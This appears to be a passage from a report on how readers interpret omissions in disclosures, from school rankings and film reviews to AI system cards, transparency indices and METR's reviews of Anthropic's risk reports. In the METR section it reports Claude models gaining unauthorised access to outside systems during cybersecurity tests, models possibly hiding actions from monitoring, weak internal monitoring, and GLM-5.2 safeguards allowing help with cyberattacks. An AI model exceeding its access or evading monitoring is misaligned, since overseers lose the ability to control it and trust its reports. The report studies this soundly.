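Cost cannot explain much of this, since adding a line to a web page is almost free. Luca and Smith suggest that schools such as Stanford are countersignalling when they leave out their rankings, since applicants already know they are good. Schools mentioned more often in the *New York Times* were also less likely to display a ranking. Luca and Smith estimate that a school with twice as many mentions was about three percentage points less likely to do so.

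Schools were selective about what they did disclose. The test-preparation company Princeton Review publishes an unordered list of about 300 good schools. None of the top 50 schools mentioned being on it, whereas 30 percent of the unranked ones did. Of the schools that mentioned rankings, 72 percent described them imprecisely or incompletely, such as by calling themselves "top 20" when they were twentieth, leaving out that a ranking covered only one region, or citing an old result without the current one. Schools could choose from several publishers' rankings and dozens of specialist lists. Across five overall rankings, 15 different schools appeared in at least one top ten.

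An AI developer has similar freedom to choose which benchmarks to report, but its omissions can hide more. A school that leaves its rank off its own page hides very little because applicants can look it up in a minute, whereas nobody can look up the result of an unpublished safety test.

Luca and Smith examined schools' websites and did not measure applicants' reactions. A recent study by Chris Moos of Oxford's business school comes closer to doing so. Ethier (2026) reports in *In The Rankings Game, B-Schools Can ‘Lose by Gaining’* that Moos counted how many applicants paid to send their admission-test scores to each MBA programme and looked for combinations of rankings and accreditations associated with high or low interest. Programmes absent from as many as three MBA rankings still attracted strong interest if they did well elsewhere. Programmes absent from every MBA ranking, which relied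 on accreditation or the university's general standing, attracted less.

So applicants seem to judge an omission by its context, which is sensible, but the evidence is thin. Only 144 yearly observations from 64 schools, out of a pool of more than 6,600, had the necessary data, and they date from 2014 to 2018. A school may also be missing from a ranking because it failed to qualify. The main limitation is that the number of scores sent measures interest in a school, not whether applicants overestimated the schools that were missing.

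### What market data leave open

In a column for VoxEU, Jin, Luca and Martin argued that naive consumers may be a more fundamental cause of incomplete disclosure than the outside factors economists usually blame, but their evidence came from the laboratory. In a market, the same amount of silence can have several explanations: disclosure is expensive, the seller has nothing to disclose or buyers think so, the best sellers feel no need to disclose, or buyers are naive. The first three can occur even when buyers reason perfectly. Sellers also make mistakes. If the estimates for films are right, studios could have withheld many more bad films than they did.

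Purchases are an imperfect measure of what buyers believe. A shopper who buys the salad dressing with the most fat may have guessed the fat content correctly and like the taste. Before 1998, diners in Los Angeles may have cared a great deal about hygiene but been unable to judge it. To show that buyers misinterpret nondisclosure, a researcher needs to know what information sellers withheld, how buyers responded, and how the same buyers would have responded to the same product if they had known that information.

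The film study comes closest to a full test of how people interpret omissions. It uses late reviews to measure the hidden quality of the films, ticket sales to measure how audiences responded, and screened films with equally bad reviews to estimate what would have happened with disclosure. The other studies lack at least one of these. The Los Angeles study has the hidden scores and the revenue, but diners may have misunderstood the rules of the scheme rather than what a missing score implied.

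Even the film evidence has two gaps. Studios never withheld a film from critics if it scored 67 or more out of 100, so nobody knows how audiences would interpret a lack of reviews for a good one. More seriously, Brown and colleagues accept that many cinema-goers probably don't know whether critics have seen a film, and people who don't notice that reviews are missing aren't misinterpreting their absence. The studio earns the same either way, but the difference matters to anyone hoping to help audiences. A notice on the poster would inform people who hadn't noticed, but it might do little for those who, like the receivers at Harvard, notice that information is missing and still misjudge what that means.

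### How buyers find out they were wrong

Cinema-goers get feedback about as quickly as any consumer could. A ticket cost $6.71 on average in 2005, and the buyer knew two hours later whether the film was bad. Prompt feedback worked well in the laboratory, but the gain from withholding still grew over the decade in cinemas.

Brown and colleagues guess that this happens because people aged 12 to 24 buy a third of tickets, so inexperienced viewers keep replacing those who have learned. Viewers also get incomplete feedback. A disappointed viewer learns that the film was bad but, unlike the receivers at Harvard, has no particular reason to connect this with the lack of reviews the week before.

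Studios were better placed to learn because there are few of them, they release many films, and they see box-office revenue within days. They tripled the share of films they withheld.

In other markets, people learn this lesson slowly or never. Most people choose a business school once and never find out how the alternatives would have turned out. Nobody feels the difference between 10 grams of fat and 14. Restaurants fall in between, because diners can see a dirty bathroom and remember a bad meal. An article in the magazine Choices reports that restaurant chains, which have a reputation to protect, kept cleaner kitchens on average than independents. But serious illness is rare. Los Angeles County, with around 20,000 restaurants, recorded 309 to 431 hospital admissions a year for food-related digestive illness in the late 1990s. A diner could ignore hygiene for a lifetime without ending up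 in hospital, and one who fell ill might blame the wrong meal.

The VoxEU column concedes that telling every consumer the true quality after each purchase would cost too much in most markets. With AI, the difficulty depends on what the developer left out. If a system card omits a poor coding score, customers will discover the weakness within days. A dangerous capability or a tendency to evade oversight may do no visible harm for years, and the first visible harm could be very large.

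Suppose a regulator lets 20 omissions pass, and each conceals a flaw with a 1 percent chance of causing a serious incident in any given year. The chance of no serious incident is 82 percent (0.99^20) in the first year and 37 percent over five years. These probabilities are invented and assume that the flaws are independent, but the same arithmetic applies to rare harms. A regulator could therefore misjudge all 20 omissions and see no serious incidents. The developers, however, would know within weeks of publication whether anyone had complained about the omissions.

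## Counts of what AI developers leave out

The film study worked because critics eventually showed how bad the withheld films were. Researchers studying AI documents have mostly been limited to counting omissions, which shows how common they are but rarely what developers left out. The totals also depend on how researchers classify a blank. Some treat it as a failure to disclose, some record only that they found nothing, and some warn that the developer may have run the test privately.

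### 857 Chinese models

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. These figures do not account for the other 13 models, which may have been released with general safety claims that SemiAnalysis did not count as results.

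Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or attempts to get around a model's safeguards. If a developer published a result for the main model in a family, SemiAnalysis did not apply it to the other sizes and versions.

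Suppose a company releases one large model and nine smaller versions, and publishes thorough safety results for the large one only. The company would score 10 percent under SemiAnalysis's rule and 100 percent under a count of model families. SemiAnalysis's stricter rule suits a customer who is about to install one of the smaller versions, which may behave differently from the large one, but it is a poor measure of how much testing the company does. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages, because the companies name and divide their releases differently. The sample also includes 116 research models, and developers might see less need to publish safety reports for these.

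SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so the 3.6 percent does not show how much less Chinese companies disclose than American ones. Leading American companies publish cards for major launches, but those launches are not comparable with a count that includes every minor version.

### Thirty agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as booking a trip or updating a company's sales records. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025, across 45 fields. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23.

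The paper reports no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17 percent. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives the number as 198, or 15 percent. The agents with the most gaps in safety information also differ. In the paper they are agents that automate business tasks, with 66 percent of safety fields blank, and in the press release they are browser agents, with 64 percent. These differences are small, but they are a reason not to give much weight to close rankings.

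The blank entries were concentrated in the safety fields, which matters more than their total number. Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, and 135 of their 240 entries (56 percent) were blank. By the paper's figures, about 8 percent of the entries in the other fields were blank.

Part of this difference arises because Staufer and colleagues recorded only information about the agent itself. Anthropic's card for Claude, for example, does not count as disclosure for an agent that runs on Claude. This rule is sensible, since an agent that can spend a user's money can fail in ways that a test of the model alone would miss. But it means an agent's entry can be blank even when there are hundreds of pages about the underlying model.

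### An average that fell

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which other products run. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The scores are for each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and these models are now old.

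The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and much of the sharp fall in 2025 could come from changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and made some of the others stricter. In 2024, for example, a developer could get credit for saying that its model could do "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. The sample also changed. All 14 companies in 2024 submitted their own reports, compared with seven of the 13 in 2025, and the researchers compiled the rest from public sources.

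Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Comparing one company's disclosure of the same item across years gives better evidence of a decline than the average does.

### Fixed lists and changing cards

To count omissions, a researcher needs a list of what a document should contain. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words and tried to condense each to the size of a trading card. They had trouble finding comparable results. Some developers reported dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful, and even when two cards reported the same benchmark, the test conditions often differed.

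A developer may also drop a benchmark because its models now score near the maximum, or replace it with a harder test of its own. An auditor using last year's list of benchmarks would record an omission even where the developer had improved its testing. But if the auditor accepts any substitute, the developer can choose tests on which its models do well.

The new state and EU rules may eventually provide a common list. In July 2026, with American and European deadlines approaching, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The timing suggests these rules were having an effect, but a fuller framework does not show that a company complies with SB 53.

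### What a blank is worth

Wan and colleagues score a blank as zero. This is fair for facts the developer must know, such as how much data it used. It is also fair for other items if the reader remembers that the score measures openness. A zero for risk evaluation does not mean that the model failed an evaluation or that the developer never ran one.

Developers can earn a point for some gaps by explaining them. A developer can say that a contract forbids disclosure, or that another company holds the information, provided it names that company. On several indicators, it can also say that it doesn't engage in the practice the indicator covers. This rule rewards developers for helping readers distinguish information that is withheld from information the developer doesn't have, which NTIA found hard to do from the cards alone. But it also makes the scores harder to interpret. IBM and Writer disclosed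 that they lack key information about how their business customers use their models, and they scored 80 and 100 percent on usage data, when the average was 25 percent. Someone who saw only those scores might think that both companies had published detailed usage figures.

Staufer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of entry that would all be recorded as zero in a simple count. "None found" means they found no public information, "None" means they confirmed the thing does not exist, and "Not applicable" means the question does not fit the agent. This is the most informative of the schemes, but much of the benefit disappears when someone adds up the blanks and reports the total in a headline.

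A "none found" entry also depends on how well the researchers searched. For the six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues used both people and an AI agent to search for information. On average, the agent found something the people had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the people found something the agent had missed on eight. The researchers then sent all 13 companies their draft scores, and the replies raised the average score by almost ten points. Many of the original blanks were therefore failed searches, misunderstandings or things a company was willing to disclose when asked. Staufer and colleagues also asked developers for corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so more errors of this kind may remain in their index.

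SemiAnalysis records whether a result is public and correctly warns that the absence of a published result does not prove that no test was run. Its finding therefore covers only what an outsider can check. Someone repeating the finding can easily lose this distinction by changing "developers published safety results for 3.6 percent of releases" to "developers tested 3.6 percent of releases."

### DeepSeek under different rules

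DeepSeek did not submit a report, so Wan and colleagues' team compiled one for its R1 model. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the reason for each score. DeepSeek got zero on five indicators where it had said nothing but would have earned a point by saying that the answer was "none":

- free or subsidised access for outside researchers
- independent evaluators who tested the model before release
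- contractors who assessed its risks
- measures against theft of the model's weights
- thresholds at which a risk would delay or block release

DeepSeek's total was 32. If the true answer was "none" in all five cases, it could have raised its score to 37, above OpenAI's 35, by writing five sentences, without running a test or adding a safeguard. That increase would be reasonable in a measure of openness, because readers would have learned five things, but it would make no sense in a measure of safety.

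Another problem is that the index has no "not applicable" score. That would describe R1 better than a zero on the theft indicator, because DeepSeek lets anyone download the model's weights for free, which left nothing to steal after release.

The rules can also lead to different conclusions about which of two developers is more open. The table applies the rules to four things a developer might publish about outside testing before release, and treats the agent index's labels as if they covered models. DeepSeek is in the top row.

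| What the developer publishes | Wan and colleagues | Staufer and colleagues | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | None found | No result |
| A statement that no outsider tested the model | 1 | None | No result |
| The tester's name, terms and payment, but no findings | 1 | Information found | No result |
| The tester's findings, but not the terms or payment | 0 | Information found | Result |

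The last two rows reverse the order. Wan and colleagues favor the developer that explains who did the testing and under what conditions, while SemiAnalysis favors the one that publishes what the tester found. A buyer would want both kinds of information, since a finding is worth less if the developer could have blocked its publication.

A developer might still prefer to say nothing and accept a score of zero. In laboratory experiments, receivers thought too highly of senders who disclosed nothing. If readers of AI documents make the same mistake, a developer that writes "we have no thresholds for delaying a release" could look worse to them than one that leaves the subject out.

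### Do the gaps look strategic?

If developers hide bad news, gaps should be most common where results are likely to be unfavourable, and there is some sign that they are. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published tests of the models' risks at release. They suggest that good capability scores help to sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. The difference was smaller among the 30 agents, where developers reported capability benchmarks for nine and internal safety results for five. Staufer and colleagues call the pattern a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish reassuring principles but release evidence selectively.

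This pattern does not show that the missing risk results were bad. A company that expects to be sued over any risk it documents has a reason to withhold even a fairly good result, and some companies may not have run the tests.

Companies must know most of the details of how they trained their models, but they probably leave many out because disclosure could harm their business. On average, they satisfied 15 percent of the indicators on the properties of their data and 26 percent of those on computing power. Copyright holders are suing several developers over training data, and companies may regard their use of computing power as a competitive advantage. This motive is hard to separate from the wish to hide unfavourable facts, however, because a list of pirated books would both expose a company to lawsuits and reflect badly on it.

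Cost does not explain all of the variation either. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most three. IBM sells mainly to businesses. These customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products, so they have reason to ask about it. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the variation comes from how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

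Readers also have to consider that Chinese models may undergo tests that only the government sees. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese developers have to run a battery of tests and submit them to regulators. Most of this testing concerns political and social content that the state wants to control, so a Chinese developer that publishes nothing about harmful output may well have results on file. Readers can't assume the same for biological weapons or loss of control. SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

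Other results are public but anonymous. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, which found serious safety and security risks in Chinese models but in most cases did not say which model had which result. SemiAnalysis's count required a named model, so it could not include such findings. In December 2025, reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* praised Chinese firms for practices that domestic law requires, such as reporting incidents. A developer that looks secretive in a count of publications can therefore still look fairly accountable in a review of its legal duties.

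### What the same count could mean

Under the theory of silence, the same total can fit very different amounts of withholding. If the only obstacle to disclosure is that some developers have no evidence, the missing-evidence formula implies that developers tested about 61 of the 857 Chinese releases and hid about half of the results. If the obstacle is the cost of publishing, the 3.6 percent disclosure rate is consistent with developers having tested all 857 and withheld 826 results. Neither model is realistic for this sample, but SemiAnalysis's figures alone are not enough to choose between them.

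Nine results were available by launch, and the other 22 came later. The developers may have finished testing late or waited until publication suited them. To tell which, a researcher would need to know when each test took place and what outsiders had reported in the meantime.

Counts also don't show whether a developer published only its most favorable results. A developer that runs fifty safety tests and publishes the best three gets the same credit from SemiAnalysis and the agent index as one that runs a single test and publishes it. A rise in the number of filled fields could therefore come from more honest reporting or from more selective reporting.

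Independent testing could fill some of these gaps, especially for models whose weights anyone can download. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison. But the model seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI had tested. One mixed result is weak evidence about whether models without published safety results are generally less safe. An outside body could check this by running the same tests on models with and without published results.

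## How readers of AI safety documents respond to gaps

Researchers have little direct evidence on how readers interpret gaps in AI documents. A few small studies tested or interviewed people who use model documentation, and a larger literature covers labels on news stories and images. In none of these studies did researchers give people a system card with one result removed and ask what they thought the result was. The studies therefore cannot show whether readers of system cards are more or less naive about omissions than the students at Harvard.

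Reviewers, politicians, journalists and customers have also commented on gaps in real AI safety documents. Their comments are about the kind of document this section covers, but people who read these documents closely enough to complain in public are not typical readers.

### People who use model documentation

*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports interviews about ordinary model cards and an interactive version. One interviewee said that some people read all the documentation first while others turn to it only when they hit a problem, and wondered how many would read a whole card in advance on the job. They thought that people without training in machine learning would not know what to look for or ask. Another interviewee said that people in health care often fixate on a few summary measures of accuracy.

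These are opinions about how other people read. If the opinions are right, many readers never reach the step that receivers got wrong in the laboratory.

*How do I fool you?* (2019) is the study that comes closest to varying an omission. It asked 41 experts in a model's field whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, based on a simplified explanation of how it reaches its decisions. Two of the three explanations led experts to trust the model, although experts found it untrustworthy when they could see its actual workings. Their trust depended mainly on whether the explanation included race and gender.

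Apparently the experts assumed that a factor missing from the explanation played no part in the model. This is somewhat understandable, because an explanation is supposed to cover whatever drives a model's decisions, so a missing factor suggests an unimportant one. There is no similar guarantee that the tests left out of a system card are unimportant. The experts also reported whether they trusted the model, not how likely they thought it was to use race.

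A document might also reassure people merely by existing. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a review of 21 studies of trust in machine learning, describes an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which people trusted a system about equally whether they saw real explanations or placebos, which look like explanations but tell the reader nothing useful. If card readers behave this way, a developer would lose more trust by publishing no card than by publishing one with the important parts missing. Only three of the 17 reviewed studies with explanations measured trust in the explanation itself, so researchers have mostly not asked whether readers doubt the document they are reading.

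Adapting an existing design could produce better evidence. For *Trust in AutoML* (2020), researchers prepared three packets with different information about loan-approval models and asked 20 people with machine-learning experience whether they would deploy any of the models. A version for system cards could give one group a card with a poor safety result, another the same card without it, and a third a card stating that the developer had withheld the result. Each reader would then estimate the score and say whether they would deploy the model. This would separate readers' beliefs about the missing result from their trust in the developer, but it would require far more than 20 people.

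### Warnings on some items and not others

When a platform puts warnings on some false stories, people find the stories without warnings more believable. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues described this "implied truth effect" in 2020. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

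Readers are right, up to a point, to trust a headline more when it has no warning and others do. Suppose half of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers put warnings on 20 of the false ones. Of the 80 headlines without a warning, 50 are true, so the chance that an unlabelled headline is true is 62.5 percent, up from 50 percent. Someone who wrongly thinks the fact-checkers caught 45 of the 50 false headlines will estimate that chance at 91 percent. To show that people trust unlabelled headlines too much, a researcher has to compare their trust with how many of the false headlines the fact-checkers actually labelled.

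Labels that identify content as AI-generated have had less consistent effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, half of whom saw an article labeled as AI-generated. The label made the article seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. Some earlier experiments found no effect on credibility, and the paper suggests that their self-selected samples may partly explain the difference.

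This design compares a labelled article with an unlabelled one, so it cannot show whether labels on other articles make an unlabelled one more credible. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out a similar limit in an earlier experiment with images. That experiment could not examine misinformation accompanied by human-made pictures, which is where an implied truth effect would show up.

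A missing system card may count against a developer only if readers know that other developers publish system cards. This is an analogy from an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which participants read identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by people but labeled as written by a person or by AI. The AI label reduced trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of both kinds.

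The implied truth effect could apply to safety documents in two ways. Within a document, a few marked redactions might persuade readers that everything else is complete, although the author may have made other cuts without marking them. Across developers, a warning on one model might make models without one look safer. OpenAI labelled GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and a customer might wrongly assume that a rival's model without that label is less risky, when the rival may use a different scale or none.

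None of these experiments used system cards, and the analogy to them is loose. A platform or fact-checker usually attaches the warning to a news story, whereas a developer decides what to mark in its own card. Readers can also inspect an unlabelled headline, but not a test result that the developer never published.

### An expert reader with the private version

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a partly redacted report on the risks of Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it called Model 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend.

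Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever Anthropic's reason for the omission, it had concealed unfavourable information. The examples did not change the reviewers' conclusion about the overall risk, which did not rest mainly on the monitoring. For a more capable model, the quality of the monitoring would matter more, and so would the missing examples.

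The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. After hearing from the company, the reviewers changed some wording and improved part of their method but kept their conclusions. Readers can therefore take the published text as the reviewers' own view, though they cannot tell whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review.

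### What a public reader could have inferred

A careful member of the public already had reasons to doubt Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included an appendix on how the company monitors internal use, with a section on important limitations. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* told Japanese readers that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The article also reported that Anthropic had withheld some details and had expressed more concern than before that models might hide their actions from monitoring.

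Anthropic had also disclosed embarrassing episodes. The blogger thezvi discussed several in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. He found Anthropic's report reassuring only on the condition that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. A sceptical reader should ask whether it was, but could not tell from the public version.

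A redaction can still shift a reader's estimate of how strong a company's monitoring is. Suppose strong and weak monitoring are equally likely. Suppose also that a company with weak monitoring redacts examples 80 percent of the time and one with strong monitoring 40 percent of the time, since failures are riskier to publish than successes. A reader who sees a redaction should then put the chance of weak monitoring at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how public readers, who couldn't see the examples that the reviewers read, could have guessed the direction of METR's finding while remaining far from sure.

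Two months later, Anthropic described its monitoring to the public more plainly. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company's October 26 filing for its stock-market listing acknowledged that monitoring did not cover every internal and external deployment and might miss subtle misbehaviour. Companies list risks broadly in such filings, so this admission is less informative than the examples METR saw. Many readers of the August report probably saw neither the filing nor the examples. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a later post by the blogger thezvi, introduced the METR review under a heading about doubtful methods and low risk, and someone who read only the heading would not have learned that examples were withheld.

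### How METR handled other gaps

METR does not treat every omission as a bad sign. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model and counted one missing response as negative. METR objected to this, to the small sample, and to the framing of the survey questions. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

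It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. Relying on the lack of reports also means inferring from silence, but this inference is much safer because many people outside Anthropic had used the model by then, and most had no reason to hide such an achievement. The one unanswered survey question was weak evidence, since the employee might have skipped it for many reasons.

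Expert reviewers can also reveal omissions just by asking for records. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of relevant ones. Staff found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. A reader who suspected in July that Anthropic was hiding a fourth incident would have been right that there was one, but Anthropic had apparently left it out by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

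METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its terms let a company withdraw without public disclosure, and readers could not tell whether a company missing from the list had withdrawn, refused to take part or never been invited.

In November 2026 METR published further work on Anthropic, this time with extensive access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

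METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that redactions had kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would make the risks worse.

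Outsiders cannot test that explanation, but they knew what the missing material was about, what reason the company gave for withholding it, and that METR had seen it before reaching its conclusions. Readers of an ordinary system card seldom know any of this about what was left out.

### Missing and late cards in 2025

Three launches in 2025 drew public complaints because the developer published no system card at the time.

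| Model | Launch | Safety document | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Six-page card three weeks later | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None with the launch | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July | None with the launch | It had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google's omission led to the most formal response. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics believed Google had broken commitments it made at a White House meeting in 2023 and an international summit in 2024. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, stresses in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that anyone could already use the "experimental" model for free. When Google published its short card, one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome".

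In August, 60 members of the UK parliament signed an open letter organised by PauseAI's British branch, accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Fortune, 2025). Part of the dispute was whether Google had told the public about any testing by outside bodies such as government safety institutes. Google had earlier failed to answer a journalist's question about this. Around the time of the letter, Time magazine confirmed that Google DeepMind had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to the model before release.

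A reader who took Google's silence on this point as bad news would therefore have been right, but campaigners and journalists had little reason to pursue gaps that looked harmless.

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 appears in a TechCrunch article that AllSides (2025) republished in part. OpenAI had promoted the model as better than some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming. The explanation may still have been sincere, because a model can beat its predecessors at programming without being the company's most capable overall. But it had nothing to do with any test result and, like Google's label "experimental", put the model in a class for which readers were not supposed to expect a card. When a developer chooses the class itself, readers have to consider whether it chose that class to avoid publishing something.

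When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, readers first had to work out whether the company had tested the model at all. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the missing card with Musk's warnings about AI. The technology site KnowTechie wrote that, without a card, it was unclear whether anyone had tested the model for harmful behaviour. It also wrote that xAI said it had run "dangerous capability evaluations" and had not released the results.

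In theory, xAI's statement should have made the missing results look more suspicious. Yet it may have reassured people who mainly cared whether the company had done any testing. None of the coverage measured which reaction was more common.

How much criticism a gap draws depends on who has the knowledge and motive to complain. The best-known critics of xAI included Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who both knew what a developer would normally test and worked for competitors. OpenAI had itself released GPT-4.1 without a system card three months earlier, but that doesn't make Barak's criticism wrong. British legislators wrote to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, about a late card, although by then xAI had launched a model without one.

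The closest parallels in 2026 concern documents that developers did publish. David Robinson, who led the writing of the Astra card, resigned from OpenAI and wrote that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi thought the card was full of alarming information for readers able to recognise it. Robinson's complaint was about the companies' safety culture and is not evidence that OpenAI had hidden a test result. But readers deciding how far to trust the card did not have his overall judgement of the company.

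### Complaints and customers

Criticism of a missing system card does not show that anyone stopped using the model. Manton Reece, a software developer and OpenAI customer, called the lack of a card for GPT-4.1 "a little concerning" but added that he did not want to overreact, and he gave no sign that he planned to stop using OpenAI's products (Reece, 2025).

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) warned that xAI would have to do much better if it expected developers to build on Grok 4, and mentioned the model's missing system card. But he was writing about an episode in which Grok had produced racist and Nazi content, so a developer who avoided Grok that month could have done so because of the content alone.

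Other readers only noted what was missing. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed xAI's training methods and data as undisclosed, alongside product details such as the price and supported inputs. That suits readers who are comparing products, but leaves them to decide what the gaps mean.

Complaints may have influenced developers more than they influenced customers. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about a week after Fortune's first article. The pressure may have sped up publication, but Google may already have planned to publish then.

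To find out whether an omission loses a developer business, a researcher would need usage figures from before and after customers learned of it, and the same figures for a similar model that had a full card. Grok 4 would be a poor test because the scandal over its output came at the same time. GPT-4.1 might be a better test, but OpenAI holds the usage figures.

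## How regulators have treated omissions in incident reports

Unlike customers, regulators can order a company to fill a gap in a safety document and punish it for leaving one. The best records of regulators using these powers concern driverless cars, because US operators have had to report crashes to the federal government since 2021. Governments have much less experience with incident reports about general-purpose AI.

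### What Cruise told each agency

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise did next, and the company filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging by the next morning, before the company briefed any government body. The staff who gave the briefings planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything and then take questions. They did not mention the dragging themselves, and an engineer played the video from his home computer over a bad internet connection.

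| Agency | What Cruise told or showed it on October 3 | When it got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A spoken summary and a video that kept cutting out | October 3, after the meeting |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A spoken summary and a video; the two sides disagree about how much of it played | October 13 |
| CPUC | A phone call, without video | October 19 |
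| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, several times, with no faults | Saw it in the meeting on October 3 |

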